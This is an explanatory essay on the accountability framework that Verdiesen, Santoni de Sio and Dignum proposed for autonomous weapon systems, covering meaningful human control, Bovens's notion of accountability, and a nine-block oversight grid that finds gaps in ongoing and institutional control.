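# Comprehensive human oversight of autonomous weapons: the framework of Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum

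## The paper's question and what it means by accountability

Comprehensive human oversight is a framework for working out who must answer for what an autonomous weapon does, and whether that person is able to. Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed it in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published online in August 2020 and then in volume 31 of *Minds and Machines* (2021, pages 137–163). Much of the debate on such weapons focused on "meaningful human control", the demand that humans keep a morally significant kind of control over them. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum asked whether such control ensures that someone has to explain what a weapon has done. They concluded that it does not by itself, and they built a grid of nine kinds of control to find what is missing.

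Verdiesen, an officer in the Royal Netherlands Army, was a lieutenant colonel when she defended her doctorate on the subject on 3 April 2024, according to TU Delft's *Human oversight necessary for weapon systems with artificial intelligence* (2024). Dignum, of Umeå University in Sweden, and Santoni de Sio, a philosopher of technology at Delft, supervised it. The army supported the doctorate and, as Verdiesen writes in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), let her do independent research. She takes the existing law of armed conflict as given.

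### The weapon and the drone above the road

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum use a 2015 definition of autonomous weapon systems from two Dutch government advisory councils, one on international affairs and one on public international law. Under their definition, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets that match preset criteria, without human intervention, after humans have decided to deploy it. The people who deploy it also know that nobody can stop an attack after launch. Verdiesen prefers this wording because it mentions the preset criteria and ties the weapon to the military targeting process, in which a human decision comes first.

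The councils' last condition makes their definition stricter than some others. The United States Department of Defense also counts weapons as autonomous if an operator can still override them, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the department's definition as the standard view. There is no general international agreement on a definition. A United Nations expert group adopted a characterisation by consensus in September 2026, but it covers only lethal systems and, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out, leaves key questions unresolved.

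Verdiesen's dissertation uses one scenario throughout. Soldiers are clearing a road of improvised explosive devices while a pilotless armed drone protects them from above. The drone carries surveillance equipment, air-to-ground missiles and software that recognises faces, people, weapons and explosives. It is programmed to avoid a restricted zone and an electronic-warfare threat, and with several options for engaging whatever it recognises as a danger to the soldiers. Near a narrow part of the road, 300 metres from the soldiers, the drone detects movement behind a large rock.

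When Verdiesen wrote, each of these technologies existed separately, but she knew of no deployed weapon that combined them. Her scenario stops at the rock. Suppose the drone then fires a missile that kills a goatherd. Somebody should explain the death, and the authors ask who, to whom, and whether that person can.

### Responsibility before and after the event

"Who is responsible?" can be a question about duties or about fault. A parent is responsible for caring for a child, to use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but we also use the word to ask who did it when something has gone wrong. Verdiesen and her co-authors take a formal version of this distinction from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. A person A has forward-looking responsibility to B for some outcome X when A owes it to B to see to it that X happens. A has backward-looking responsibility to B for X when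 it is fitting for B to hold A responsible for X. The officer who sets the drone's restricted zone has a forward-looking responsibility to the people living along the road to draw it carefully. When the goatherd's family asks who is responsible for his death, they are asking about backward-looking responsibility.

Van de Poel describes two forward-looking kinds of responsibility, the virtue we have in mind when we call someone a responsible person and the obligation to see to it that something is the case. The backward-looking kinds are accountability, blameworthiness and liability, and much of the argument about autonomous weapons depends on distinguishing them. An accountable person has to explain what she did. A blameworthy person did wrong and has neither a justification nor an excuse. A liable person or body has to pay or bear a legal penalty. Liability is often based on fault, but it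 doesn't have to be. A state might owe the goatherd's family compensation even if no individual deserved blame.

Verdiesen and her co-authors give three conditions, again from Van de Poel, under which blame is fitting:

1. Capacity: the agent is able to act responsibly, which is to say that she has moral agency.
2. Causality: something she did, or failed to do, connects her to the outcome.
3. Wrongdoing: there is reasonable suspicion that she did something wrong or could have prevented it, and it then falls to her to show that she is not to blame.

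The drone fails the capacity condition, at least on the ordinary view of machines, so any blame must fall on a human. The commander who sent the drone out meets the capacity and causality conditions. Whether the commander meets the wrongdoing condition is harder to settle. The paper words that condition as a suspicion of wrongdoing, which is an odd basis for blame because a suspicion can turn out to be unfounded. It works better as a threshold for demanding an explanation. Van de Poel adds that an accountable person is blameworthy only if she cannot offer a reasonable excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

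### An actor, a forum and a duty to explain

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum adopt the narrow definition of accountability that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). They want something an observer can check, whereas in political speech "accountable" is mostly a compliment, close to "transparent" or "fair". Bovens treats accountability as a relationship in which one party, the actor, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to another, the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge what it hears, and the actor may face consequences.

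The actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum need not be the actor's boss, so a court that has never given the drone's operator an order can still call her to account. The obligation may be formal or informal, but there has to be one, so an army that releases footage of the strike only when it suits it is not giving account in this sense. Transparency is not enough either, because publishing a document does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

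Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a penalty distinguishes a real account from a non-committal supply of information. The penalty need only be possible, and a forum that hears a good explanation may impose none. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen often cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right, and because some forums give praise. Consequences may also come from a body other than the forum, as when auditors expose a failure and parliament then presses the minister. Although people give accounts after the event, expecting to have to give one can change how they act beforehand.

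Bovens distinguishes five types of accountability by the forum involved. The right-hand column of this table applies each type to the goatherd's death.

| Type | Forum | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Parliament and, through it, the voters | The defence minister explains the strike to members of parliament |
| Legal | Courts | A court examines whether the strike was lawful |
| Administrative | Audit offices, ombudsmen and similar independent supervisors | Auditors examine how the ministry tested the drone before buying it |
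| Professional | Supervisory bodies of a profession | An engineers' association, if it has such a body, questions the software's designer under its code of conduct |
| Social | Interest groups, non-governmental organisations and the public | A campaign group demands a public explanation from the army |

Bovens has doubts about the last type because a campaign group usually has no power to judge or impose consequences, and its relationship with the army lacks clear terms.

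### Where the account can fail

Verdiesen and colleagues identify three accountability gaps, one in the machine, one in the people who work with it and one in the institutions that oversee both.

A technical accountability gap arises when a system's design prevents anyone from retrieving information about its decisions. Suppose a prosecutor asks the drone's operator why it fired at the rock. She can describe the mission, the settings and the time of launch, but she cannot account for the shot because the drone stored nothing about what its software recognised. A soldier with a rifle could testify to what he saw without a log, but explaining the drone's shot requires a record. The commander can still explain why she sent out a weapon that keeps no records, though a court may find her explanation a poor one.

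In the socio-technical gap, a record exists but the operator cannot interpret it. The drone's flight log might contain thousands of lines of image classifications. An engineer at the manufacturer could see from them that the software mistook a herding stick for a rifle, but the operator, who learned to fly missions, never learned to read the log. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum mention motivation as well as skill, since people have less reason to understand what the machine did when nobody is likely to ask. They also cite the engineer Mary Cummings, who argued in 2006 that computer decision aids can act as a "moral buffer", where operators come to feel that the machine is in charge and offload responsibility onto it.

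The governance gap remains even when the record is complete and the operator can read it. She could explain the goatherd's death, but no institution requires her to. Her unit reports an enemy killed, nobody opens an inquiry, and she flies again the next day. Commanders and engineers can avoid questioning in the same way. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum add that such an institution would also have protected people at the bottom of the hierarchy. If the ministry bought the drone without proper tests, an inquiry could trace the death back to that purchase, when the operator might otherwise take the blame for the ministry's failure.

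In Bovens's terms, the technical and socio-technical gaps take away the explanation, while the governance gap takes away the duty to give it and the forum that would ask for it. No single repair is therefore enough. A flight recorder closes the technical gap, but an untrained operator still can't understand the log. Training helps her read it but doesn't oblige her to tell anyone what it contains. The governance gap probably does the most to keep the other two open, because an army that never has to explain a strike has little reason to pay for the recorder or the training.

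### Accountable without being to blame

The older worry about autonomous weapons was who to blame for what they do. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns as it operates, neither its maker nor its user may have enough control over its behaviour to be fairly held responsible for it. He called this a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons. He considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, and found a difficulty with each.

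Many later writers called this problem an "accountability gap", and in 2020 Verdiesen and her co-authors cited them alongside their own three gaps without separating the two ideas. Verdiesen separates them in her dissertation, where she argues that these writers mostly use "accountability" to mean blameworthiness or culpability. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof's gap, for instance, is an absence of criminal liability for serious violations of the law of war. Verdiesen's argument fits Philip Alston less well. In a 2010 report to the United Nations on targeted killings, Alston complained that states did not disclose their safeguards or how they investigated and punished wrongful killings. This gap, which arose without autonomous weapons, is a missing account in very nearly Bovens's sense.

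The distinction is useful only if a person can be accountable without being blameworthy. Suppose the operator followed every rule, the drone had passed its tests, and nobody could have foreseen that a stick held at that angle would look like a rifle. She takes the prosecutor through the log and answers his questions, and he closes the case. This meets every element of Bovens's definition, including the possibility of a penalty, although she has done nothing wrong. Ministers are regularly in this position when they answer to parliament for officials they have never met. Conversely, an officer who deletes the restricted zone to save time is to blame for what follows, even if no forum ever asks him about it.

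An inquiry that can ground the drone or rewrite its settings has real consequences even when it clears the operator, because Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend an actor's decisions as well as its power to punish. A critic might object that the hearing is an empty formality if everyone knows beforehand that no human will be found at fault. The objection has some merit, but consequences don't have to be punishments, and nobody can know that the operator is blameless until someone has heard her explanation.

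Van de Poel and Sand note the common assumption that we cannot be responsible for what lies beyond our control, but they add that one can ask which type of control each type of responsibility requires. The operator cannot call the missile back, which is a strong reason not to blame her for the shot but a much weaker reason not to ask her to explain it.

Verdiesen and her co-authors choose the narrower notion of accountability, which makes the problem more practical. An investigator can check whether a log exists, whether the operator can read it and whether anyone has the power to question her, all without a theory of moral responsibility for machines. But meeting these conditions does not solve the problem Matthias and Sparrow raised. Even with a complete log, a competent operator and a diligent court, the goatherd's family might receive a full explanation and still find nobody they could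 fairly blame. The framework therefore does not address the concern of anyone who thinks that a killing in war demands a culpable human.

Bovens's definition also sets few requirements for the forum. He separates the question of whether accountability exists from whether it is adequate, and a superior officer who questions the operator behind closed doors can satisfy every element of his definition. Verdiesen and her co-authors want supervision by an independent institution, so they need a further argument about what a forum must be able to see and do.

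## Why the authors move from human control to oversight

Most people who worried about accountability for autonomous weapons reasoned that if a person stays in control of the drone, somebody can answer for what it does. Bovens gives a reason to doubt this, because he treats accountability as only one form of control. Orders, laws and directives also control people's conduct, but they don't oblige anyone to explain it to a forum. Other scholars equate control with accountability. Jonathan Koppell wrote in 2005 that if X can induce the behaviour of Y, then X controls Y and Y is accountable to X. Taken literally, that would make the drone accountable to its operator. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum side with Bovens, so they have to work out which kinds of control oblige someone to give an account.

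### Three notions of control

Engineers understand control as a feedback loop that keeps a system's output close to its goal. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. The controllers in a nuclear power plant are far more complex but work on the same principle. Verdiesen and her co-authors find this notion too mechanical to describe the relationship between a person and an intelligent machine she has to answer for. The goatherd's death shows why. If he matched the preset criteria, the drone did what its settings specified, and the feedback loop had no error to correct. It was up to the people who wrote the criteria to judge whether they were any good.

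Social scientists usually use "control" to mean one agent's power to influence what another does, through instructions, regulations or sanctions. The authors call this the socio-technical perspective and divide control by when it is exercised, following Madalina Busuioc's work on European Union agencies in *Autonomy, Accountability and Control* (2007). Control beforehand limits what an agent may do. Ongoing control is direct and informal, and sets the agent's goals without dictating each step. Control afterwards, which Busuioc equates with accountability, applies once a principal has handed over direct control, and consists of gathering information, discussing it and judging whether the agent kept to its mandate. In interviews for a later article, *Accountability, Control and Independence*, Busuioc found that ongoing controls left some agencies with far less autonomy than their legal rules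 gave them.

The authors complain that this perspective does not explicitly cover power over intelligent machines. This is odd, since they have just said that an agent can be a technological system, but they have a point about the instruments. The director of an agency may fear for her budget or her job, but a drone has nothing to lose, so sanctions have to target the people around it.

From the governance perspective, control means that institutions supervise people's activities. Here the authors rely on Udo Pesch, who argued in 2015 that engineers have no clear forum to answer to. Engineers work between the market, the state and science, and no institution regularly requires them to build values into their designs. Their codes of conduct often lack firm institutional backing. Engineers therefore substitute methods such as Value Sensitive Design, which brings the values of the people a technology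 affects into the design process. As a result, society can judge the moral effects of a design only once people are using it.

Pesch argues that the existing institutions are too weak, but he does not reject the idea of institutional supervision, which is why the authors can build on his criticism. His argument concerns engineers in general. A military officer is subject to superiors and military law, so the argument applies more to how a company designed the drone than to how the army used it.

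### Narrow control: one operator and one weapon

None of these notions was made for autonomous weapons, and the British organisation Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" in 2013 to fill the gap. It did not settle what "meaningful" meant. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from a case that nobody would accept. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each time a weapon fires. A human has fired the weapon, but she knows nothing about the target. From campaigners' statements and from the ways armed forces already use weapons, Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful control:

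1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, to ensure effective control over its use.

Verdiesen and her co-authors object that these components apply to weapons in general. They also object that this way of thinking, which they call "narrow", focuses almost entirely on one human controller and one technical system.

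Neither objection is quite fair. Horowitz and Scharre wanted a standard that ordinary weapons could meet, because one that ruled out the sling and the catapult would reveal little about what autonomy changes. CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank that published their paper, told the United Nations talks a month after it appeared that the concepts help explain how humans control weapons that are not autonomous. Horowitz and Scharre also discuss strikes in which lawyers, staff officers and commanders choose the target and a pilot carries out the attack, and each is accountable for their own part. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that the earliest version of the concept, by Richard Moyes of Article 36, did not require physical control over the weapon. Later work included the "systems, processes, and doctrines" around the weapon as part of human control.

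A more serious problem is Horowitz and Scharre's claim that people who decide with enough information are responsible for their actions "and therefore accountable" for them. This does not follow in Bovens's sense of accountability, because even a well-informed pilot may have no forum to answer to.

### Broad control: tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of control from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that we are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is our own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help a person in the street but be unable to act on it because of the phobia. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond the person's head to include the weapon and everyone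 involved in making and using it. They then state two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define "respond" using conditionals borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system would detect children if they were present at the target, and would not register any if there were none. Its behaviour would also change if the humans' reasons changed. A system can therefore produce good results without meeting the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.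 A drone that had learned to recognise fighters by the terrain they usually cross would fail in the same way.

The reasons a system must track can be those of an operator, a programmer, a legislator or a policy-maker, and they need not be good ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control and is therefore plainly culpable. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action.

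Under the tracing condition, at least one human involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame her, or otherwise react morally to her, for those effects. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. With a weapon, responsibility may trace back to a different person or to nobody. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition then fails because each group meets only half of it.

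Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, develop the tracking condition for partly automated cars. They rank reasons by how closely each one influences what a system does. A driver's intention to brake is closest, her plan to get home is further off, and laws and social norms are further still. Since a government expresses its reasons through law, a company, a society or a state can share control of a car that responds to its reasons. In one example, a tired driver tries to steer past a wreck, but his car pulls over and calls the emergency services because its designers gave the legal duty to rescue priority over his wishes. A system can track reasons even with a delay, as when a vehicle on Mars follows its controller's intentions closely but reacts about fourteen minutes late.

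Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum call this view "broad". They accept that it improves on the narrow one but find it incomplete.

### The argument for oversight

Their argument, which they do not set out formally, comes to this:

1. Accountability always requires strong mechanisms to oversee, discuss and verify what a system does, so that people can check it against human values and norms.
2. Narrow control covers the relation between an operator and a device, and so provides no such mechanisms.
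3. Broad control admits more controllers but still leaves out institutions and their design.
4. Institutional oversight must therefore be added to control.

Their first premise is stricter than Bovens's definition, which an informal obligation and a forum with modest powers can satisfy. To support it, they turn to work on supervision. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued that to "see to it" that something happens, a person must be satisfied that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it doesn't. This describes oversight well, but Goodin is writing about how responsible people supervise their own tasks. His argument explains why a commander should keep checking the drone, but it doesn't obviously explain why an outside body should check the commander. The lawyer Erika de Wet is more useful. She distinguishes superiors who can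 impose sanctions, voluntary arrangements that depend mostly on public shaming, and supervisors outside the hierarchy who have a formal mandate and often report to a higher body. The last group, which would include an inspectorate that reports to parliament, comes closest to the independent institution the authors want.

The third premise is the weakest as it stands. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio already count the state among the possible controllers, and the tracing condition already covers designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further and call an appropriate system of social and legal rules necessary for preventing responsibility gaps. They also want institutional practices, including training and licensing, to be designed along with the machines. It is hard to argue that these papers leave out institutions, and Santoni de Sio, who co-wrote all three papers, can hardly have overlooked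 this.

The best reply is that responding to a state's reasons differs from answering to a forum. John's car stops at the wreck because legislators wanted drivers to help, but nobody has explained anything to those legislators. Tracking gives an institution influence over what the machine does, whereas accountability requires people to justify themselves to an institution afterwards. Tracing ensures that someone can do this and realises that others may blame her, but it does not give them the right to summon her. The word "verifiably" in the tracking condition leaves a similar gap, because it does not specify who verifies. The argument therefore works if the third premise is changed to say that broad control includes institutions as sources of rules and reasons but does not require one that hears accounts.

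Two constructed cases test it. In the first, the drone reliably tells a rifle from a herding stick and holds fire whenever the law and its commander's orders require it. The commander took part in the tests, knows the drone's weaknesses and accepts that people will hold her responsible for its strikes. The drone then kills two men on the road. The government has classified the mission, no court has jurisdiction, nobody informs parliament, and her superiors never ask about the strike. The drone meets the tracking condition and the commander meets the tracing condition, yet the governance gap remains. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wrote that meeting both conditions eliminates unwanted accountability gaps. This case is a counterexample if "accountability" has Bovens's sense. If they meant only that someone can fairly be held responsible, their claim may still hold.

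In the second case, the forum is a powerful parliamentary commission that can summon witnesses, hire its own experts and ground the drone. But the operator had two days' training and believed that the drone could recognise a shepherd, and nobody else who designed or deployed it understood it any better. Although she answers every question honestly, the commission cannot learn from her why the drone fired. At most it can ask the minister why the army deployed such a weapon. Oversight cannot replace control here, and the first case showed that the reverse is also true, so the 2020 paper is right to conclude that weapons need both.

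### The dissertation's stronger claim

By 2024 the case against relying on control had changed. In the opening chapter of her dissertation, Verdiesen writes that meaningful human control alone "will not suffice" to minimise the unintended consequences of autonomous weapons. Her first two reasons are that people in different fields understand control differently and that the literature on autonomous weapons offers no consistent, usable concept of it. Her third, more ambitious reason is that standard engineering and military concepts of control include a capacity to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has once an autonomous weapon is on its way. She is less definite about what should follow, since she proposes a focus on oversight "instead of" meaningful human control but calls this focus "complementary" on the next page.

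The point about launched weapons does not affect tracking or tracing. Whether the drone would have held fire for a stick depends on how the drone works, and whether the commander understood the drone depends on her training, so neither depends on being able to recall the missile. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that control need not be direct or close to the event in time. Verdiesen concedes this at the end of her second chapter, repeating the 2020 paper's remark that their account does not always require a human controller with direct power.

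The objection also does not apply to the narrow view. Horowitz and Scharre hold that people can have effective control over "fire and forget" weapons if they understand how the weapons behave and where they fail. They reject a demand by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on military robots, that humans be able to abort every attack, because nobody could ever call back a thrown rock. Verdiesen's objection does count against that demand, but largely because her definition already specifies that humans cannot stop an attack after launch. The objection would not apply to a weapon with an override, though its operator might still not be accountable to anyone.

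Like the operator, a supervising institution cannot recall a missile in flight. If being unable to intervene were enough to rule out human control, it would also rule out overseeing the attack while it was under way. A supervising body can still refuse to approve the drone beforehand, question the people who sent it, or ground it before the next flight. The case for adding such a body rests on the 2020 argument about who must answer to whom, and it would be just as strong if the operator could stop the missile in mid-air.

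## The nine-block framework and the gaps it finds

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum borrow a model from the study of cyberspace to identify which parts of oversight exist and which are missing. In 2015 Jan van den Berg described cyberspace as three rings, a model that *A Basic Set of Mental Models* sets out in English. The inner ring is the information technology, and the middle ring is what people do with it, such as raising funds or hacking into computers. The outer ring consists of the rules that organise the other two.

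The authors redraw the rings as the three rows of a table. The technical layer is the weapon, the socio-technical layer is the people who work with it, and the governance layer is the institutions above both. These rows correspond to the engineering, socio-technical and governance notions of control. Three columns, for the time before, during and after deployment, divide the table into nine blocks. For each block, the authors then looked for an instrument in the Dutch armed forces that performs that block's function, and asked what changes when the weapon is autonomous.

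| Block | What it requires | Dutch instrument | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance, before | Institutions settle who must give account and to which forum | Mission mandate from the United Nations or NATO, which sets the mission's tasks without details on weapons | No change |
| 2. Governance, during | An institution oversees the weapon in use (the authors found no such process in the literature) | Targeting process, a six-phase planning cycle that the armed forces run themselves | Gap: no independent body monitors the weapon's actions |
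| 3. Governance, after | A forum can demand an account and impose sanctions | Published evaluation for parliament, covering the rules of engagement and the number of weapon deployments; sometimes a second review after five years | No change |
| 4. Socio-technical, before | Operators know the weapon's abilities and limits and set the right control measures | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility | Same instruments, but operators may need new training |
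| 5. Socio-technical, during | Operators understand what the weapon is doing and can interact with it | Forward air controller, who can apply different levels of control to a weapon's release | Gap: nobody controls the weapon's specific actions |
| 6. Socio-technical, after | Operators can assess the weapon's behaviour and account for it | After-action report on each weapon deployment, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor | No change |
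| 7. Technical, before | The weapon receives the right input | Weapon control status, which fixes the level of control over the weapon | Humans enter the target criteria |
| 8. Technical, during | A feedback mechanism compares output with goals | Guidance in some missiles; most weapons have no feedback after launch | The weapon runs the feedback loop itself |
| 9. Technical, after | People can verify and understand the output and the processes behind it | Battle damage assessment, covering the military effect and collateral damage | No change |

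Before the drone takes off, the rules of engagement follow from the mandate, and they in turn determine the options for the weapon control status. After the strike, the damage assessment goes into the after-action report, and these reports should inform the evaluation that parliament reads.

The authors conclude that Dutch practice has a control mechanism in every block, but this is generous, because a mechanism can exist in a block without meeting the block's requirement. Block 1 requires a forum and clear roles for those who give and receive accounts, whereas a mandate, as they describe it, lists the tasks of a mission. Block 8 requires feedback during the attack, which they say most weapons lack.

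### How an empty block weakens the others

The blocks depend on one another for information, so a gap in one can cause gaps in others. The paper's main example starts in block 2. If no institution oversees a weapon during deployment, nobody supervises the operator's ongoing control in block 5, and that control may weaken. When the operator gives her account in block 6, no institution can independently confirm it, because none was monitoring the deployment. The review in block 3 then relies on an unverified account.

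The link between blocks 2 and 6 is the strongest part of this chain. After the goatherd's death, the prosecutor might receive an after-action report that the drone had engaged an armed man, and have no independent record to compare it with. The link between blocks 2 and 5 is weaker, since an operator can watch a drone attentively without an inspector overseeing her. The chain also does not establish that anyone has to watch the drone live, because inspectors could check the operator's account just as well from a sealed recorder that her unit could not alter.

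Findings from the post-mission review (block 3) also often fail to reach the next mandate (block 1). Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum suggest that this is because the United Nations or NATO drafts the mandate while each country conducts its own review, and a national view is hard to fit into a multilateral document. For example, the Dutch might learn from the goatherd's death that drones need wider restricted zones near grazing land, but the next mandate could still omit the subject. Lessons are easier to apply in the lower layers, where the armed forces control both the review and the changes that follow. Commanders can change the rules of engagement after reading the after-action reports.

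In 2020 the authors recommended closing this loop but did not say who should do it. Verdiesen later proposed giving the task to the committees that review new weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Very few countries have a formal review procedure, and countries interpret the duty to review differently, so she also wants an international standard. Her proposal would get the lessons to the people who judge whether a new weapon is lawful, but they don't write mission mandates, so the loop that the authors found broken in 2020 would stay open.

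### Executive autonomy and the two gaps

Everything so far applies to any weapon, so to find out what autonomy changes, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum use a formula from Castelfranchi and Falcone (2003), "x is autonomous about μ with respect to y". For example, a drone (x) is autonomous about its route (μ) with respect to its operator (y) if she sets the destination and the drone works out how to get there. Castelfranchi had already argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is relational. On this view, calling a drone autonomous is incomplete without saying what it is autonomous about and from whom, since the same drone may choose its route but not control whether it takes off.

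Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish three kinds of autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy chooses the means to a goal that someone else has set. An agent with goal autonomy sets its own goals, and one with social autonomy can carry out its goals without other agents. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum argue that even a "fully" autonomous weapon has at most executive autonomy, because humans set its goals and decide to deploy it. Schraagen (2024) similarly argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that systems have only bounded autonomy, just as people have only what Herbert Simon called "bounded rationality".

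"At most executive autonomy" is less reassuring than it sounds, because a goal can easily be redescribed as a means. In their own example, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum label the drone's route as the goal μ but then classify the case as autonomy over means. If the goal is to keep the soldiers safe, killing the man behind the rock is a means to it, so the choice of whom to kill falls within executive autonomy.

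Executive autonomy leaves the first and last columns of the grid largely intact. Humans still enter the target criteria, under the rules of engagement and within the mandate. Afterwards they still assess the damage, file the report and evaluate the mission. The authors even judge the existing instruments sufficient to limit an operation's area and duration and the deployment of weapons. The two gaps are in the middle column:

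- In block 5, nobody controls the specific actions by which the weapon reaches its goal, because executive autonomy means that the weapon chooses those actions independently of its operator. The authors link this to the socio-technical accountability gap.
- In block 2, no independent institution monitors those actions. They link this to the governance accountability gap.

They suggest three possible remedies and leave the design to later work. The first is a monitoring process in block 2, for which they would draw on research on policy and organisations. The second is a mechanism in block 5, where they want to study whether the broad notion of meaningful human control could fill the gap. The third is a technical mechanism in block 8 to control the system's goal. Engineers and policy-makers often propose this as a substitute for what is missing in block 5. They expect any of these remedies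 to require changes in the other columns too.

The block 8 remedy would not have saved the goatherd if he matched the criteria, because the drone would have been pursuing its goal. Tracking depends mostly on design and set-up, so a tracking remedy for block 5 would fill a gap during deployment with work that people do beforehand.

### Where the gap in block 5 comes from

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum define an autonomous weapon as one that nobody can stop after launch, so the operator's lack of control after launch follows from the definition. Block 5 is empty because the operator cannot redirect the weapon. Executive autonomy alone would not leave it empty, because ongoing control, in Busuioc's sense, never meant dictating each step. The director of a European agency chooses her own steps, but officials can telephone her and change her priorities. An operator who could do the same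 with a drone in flight would have ongoing control of it, even though the drone still chose its own means.

Verdiesen's dissertation discusses a definition without this condition, which Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022. It covers weapons with or without human control after deployment. Verdiesen keeps the Dutch definition because of its preset criteria and prior human decision, but those reasons would apply equally to a weapon with an abort button.

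The authors' best reply is that even partly autonomous weapons with such a button may be too complex and fast for operators to supervise effectively or stop. An override is of little use if a drone recognises a target and fires within a second. The gap would then exist whichever definition one prefers. But the authors call this an open question and give no figures on how quickly operators react. The answer will also differ between weapons, since a drone that circles for ten minutes before firing gives operators time to intervene that a missile-defence system does not.

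Another difficulty is that nobody can call back a fire-and-forget missile either. The forward air controller who fills block 5 in Dutch practice controls the release of a weapon, and for most weapons control ends there. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum therefore compare control up to release for ordinary weapons with control after launch for autonomous ones. If control up to release is enough, the drone meets the requirement, because a human decided to launch it. An ordinary fire-and-forget missile would also fail a requirement for control after launch.

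The real difference is more probably the choice of target. When a controller clears a pilot to fire at a particular truck, somebody has picked that truck and can explain why. When the drone fires at the goatherd, humans have picked the road and the criteria, but nobody has picked him. This is the best defence of the block 5 gap because it directly affects who can give an account, whether or not anyone can recall the missile. But the difference is one of degree. A soldier who lays an anti-tank mine can explain why he put it there, but not why it destroyed one vehicle rather than another. An autonomous weapon can make this problem much larger by searching a wide area and classifying what it finds with software that its users may only partly understand.

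### An empty block 2 and a missing technical gap

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum first find nothing in the literature to fill block 2. They then fill it with the Dutch targeting process, which runs from the commander's objectives through target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, and mission planning and execution to an assessment of the results. When they turn to autonomous weapons, they require an independent institution, which leaves the block empty again because the armed forces run the targeting process themselves. The process could not meet this requirement for piloted aircraft either, so if independence is necessary, the gap existed before weapons became autonomous.

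The meaning of "during deployment" is also unclear here. Most of the targeting process takes place before anyone launches a particular weapon, so it belongs in the middle column only if "deployment" refers to the whole mission. Approving the drone's mission on Monday does not amount to watching the drone on Tuesday. In 2020, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum listed the targeting process in block 4, before deployment, as well as in block 2. Verdiesen removed it from block 4 in her dissertation, which makes the table neater but leaves the meaning of "deployment" unsettled.

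The authors do point out the lack of independence while still describing ordinary Dutch practice. They compare soldiers in this respect with Pesch's engineers, and note that military courts hear cases only after the event. The gap may also matter more with an autonomous weapon, because investigators can ask the pilot of an aircraft what she saw, but there may be no such witness to the drone's strike. That makes an independent record more valuable and is a good reason to fill block 2, but it does not support the claim, which Verdiesen repeats in 2024, that the gap arises when autonomy is introduced.

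The technical accountability gap, in which nobody can retrieve information about the machine's decisions, is not among the final two gaps. One would expect it in block 9, which requires people to understand the weapon's output and the processes behind it. A battle damage assessment covers only the output, so assessors could establish that the missile killed a man carrying a stick, but not why the software classified the stick as a rifle.

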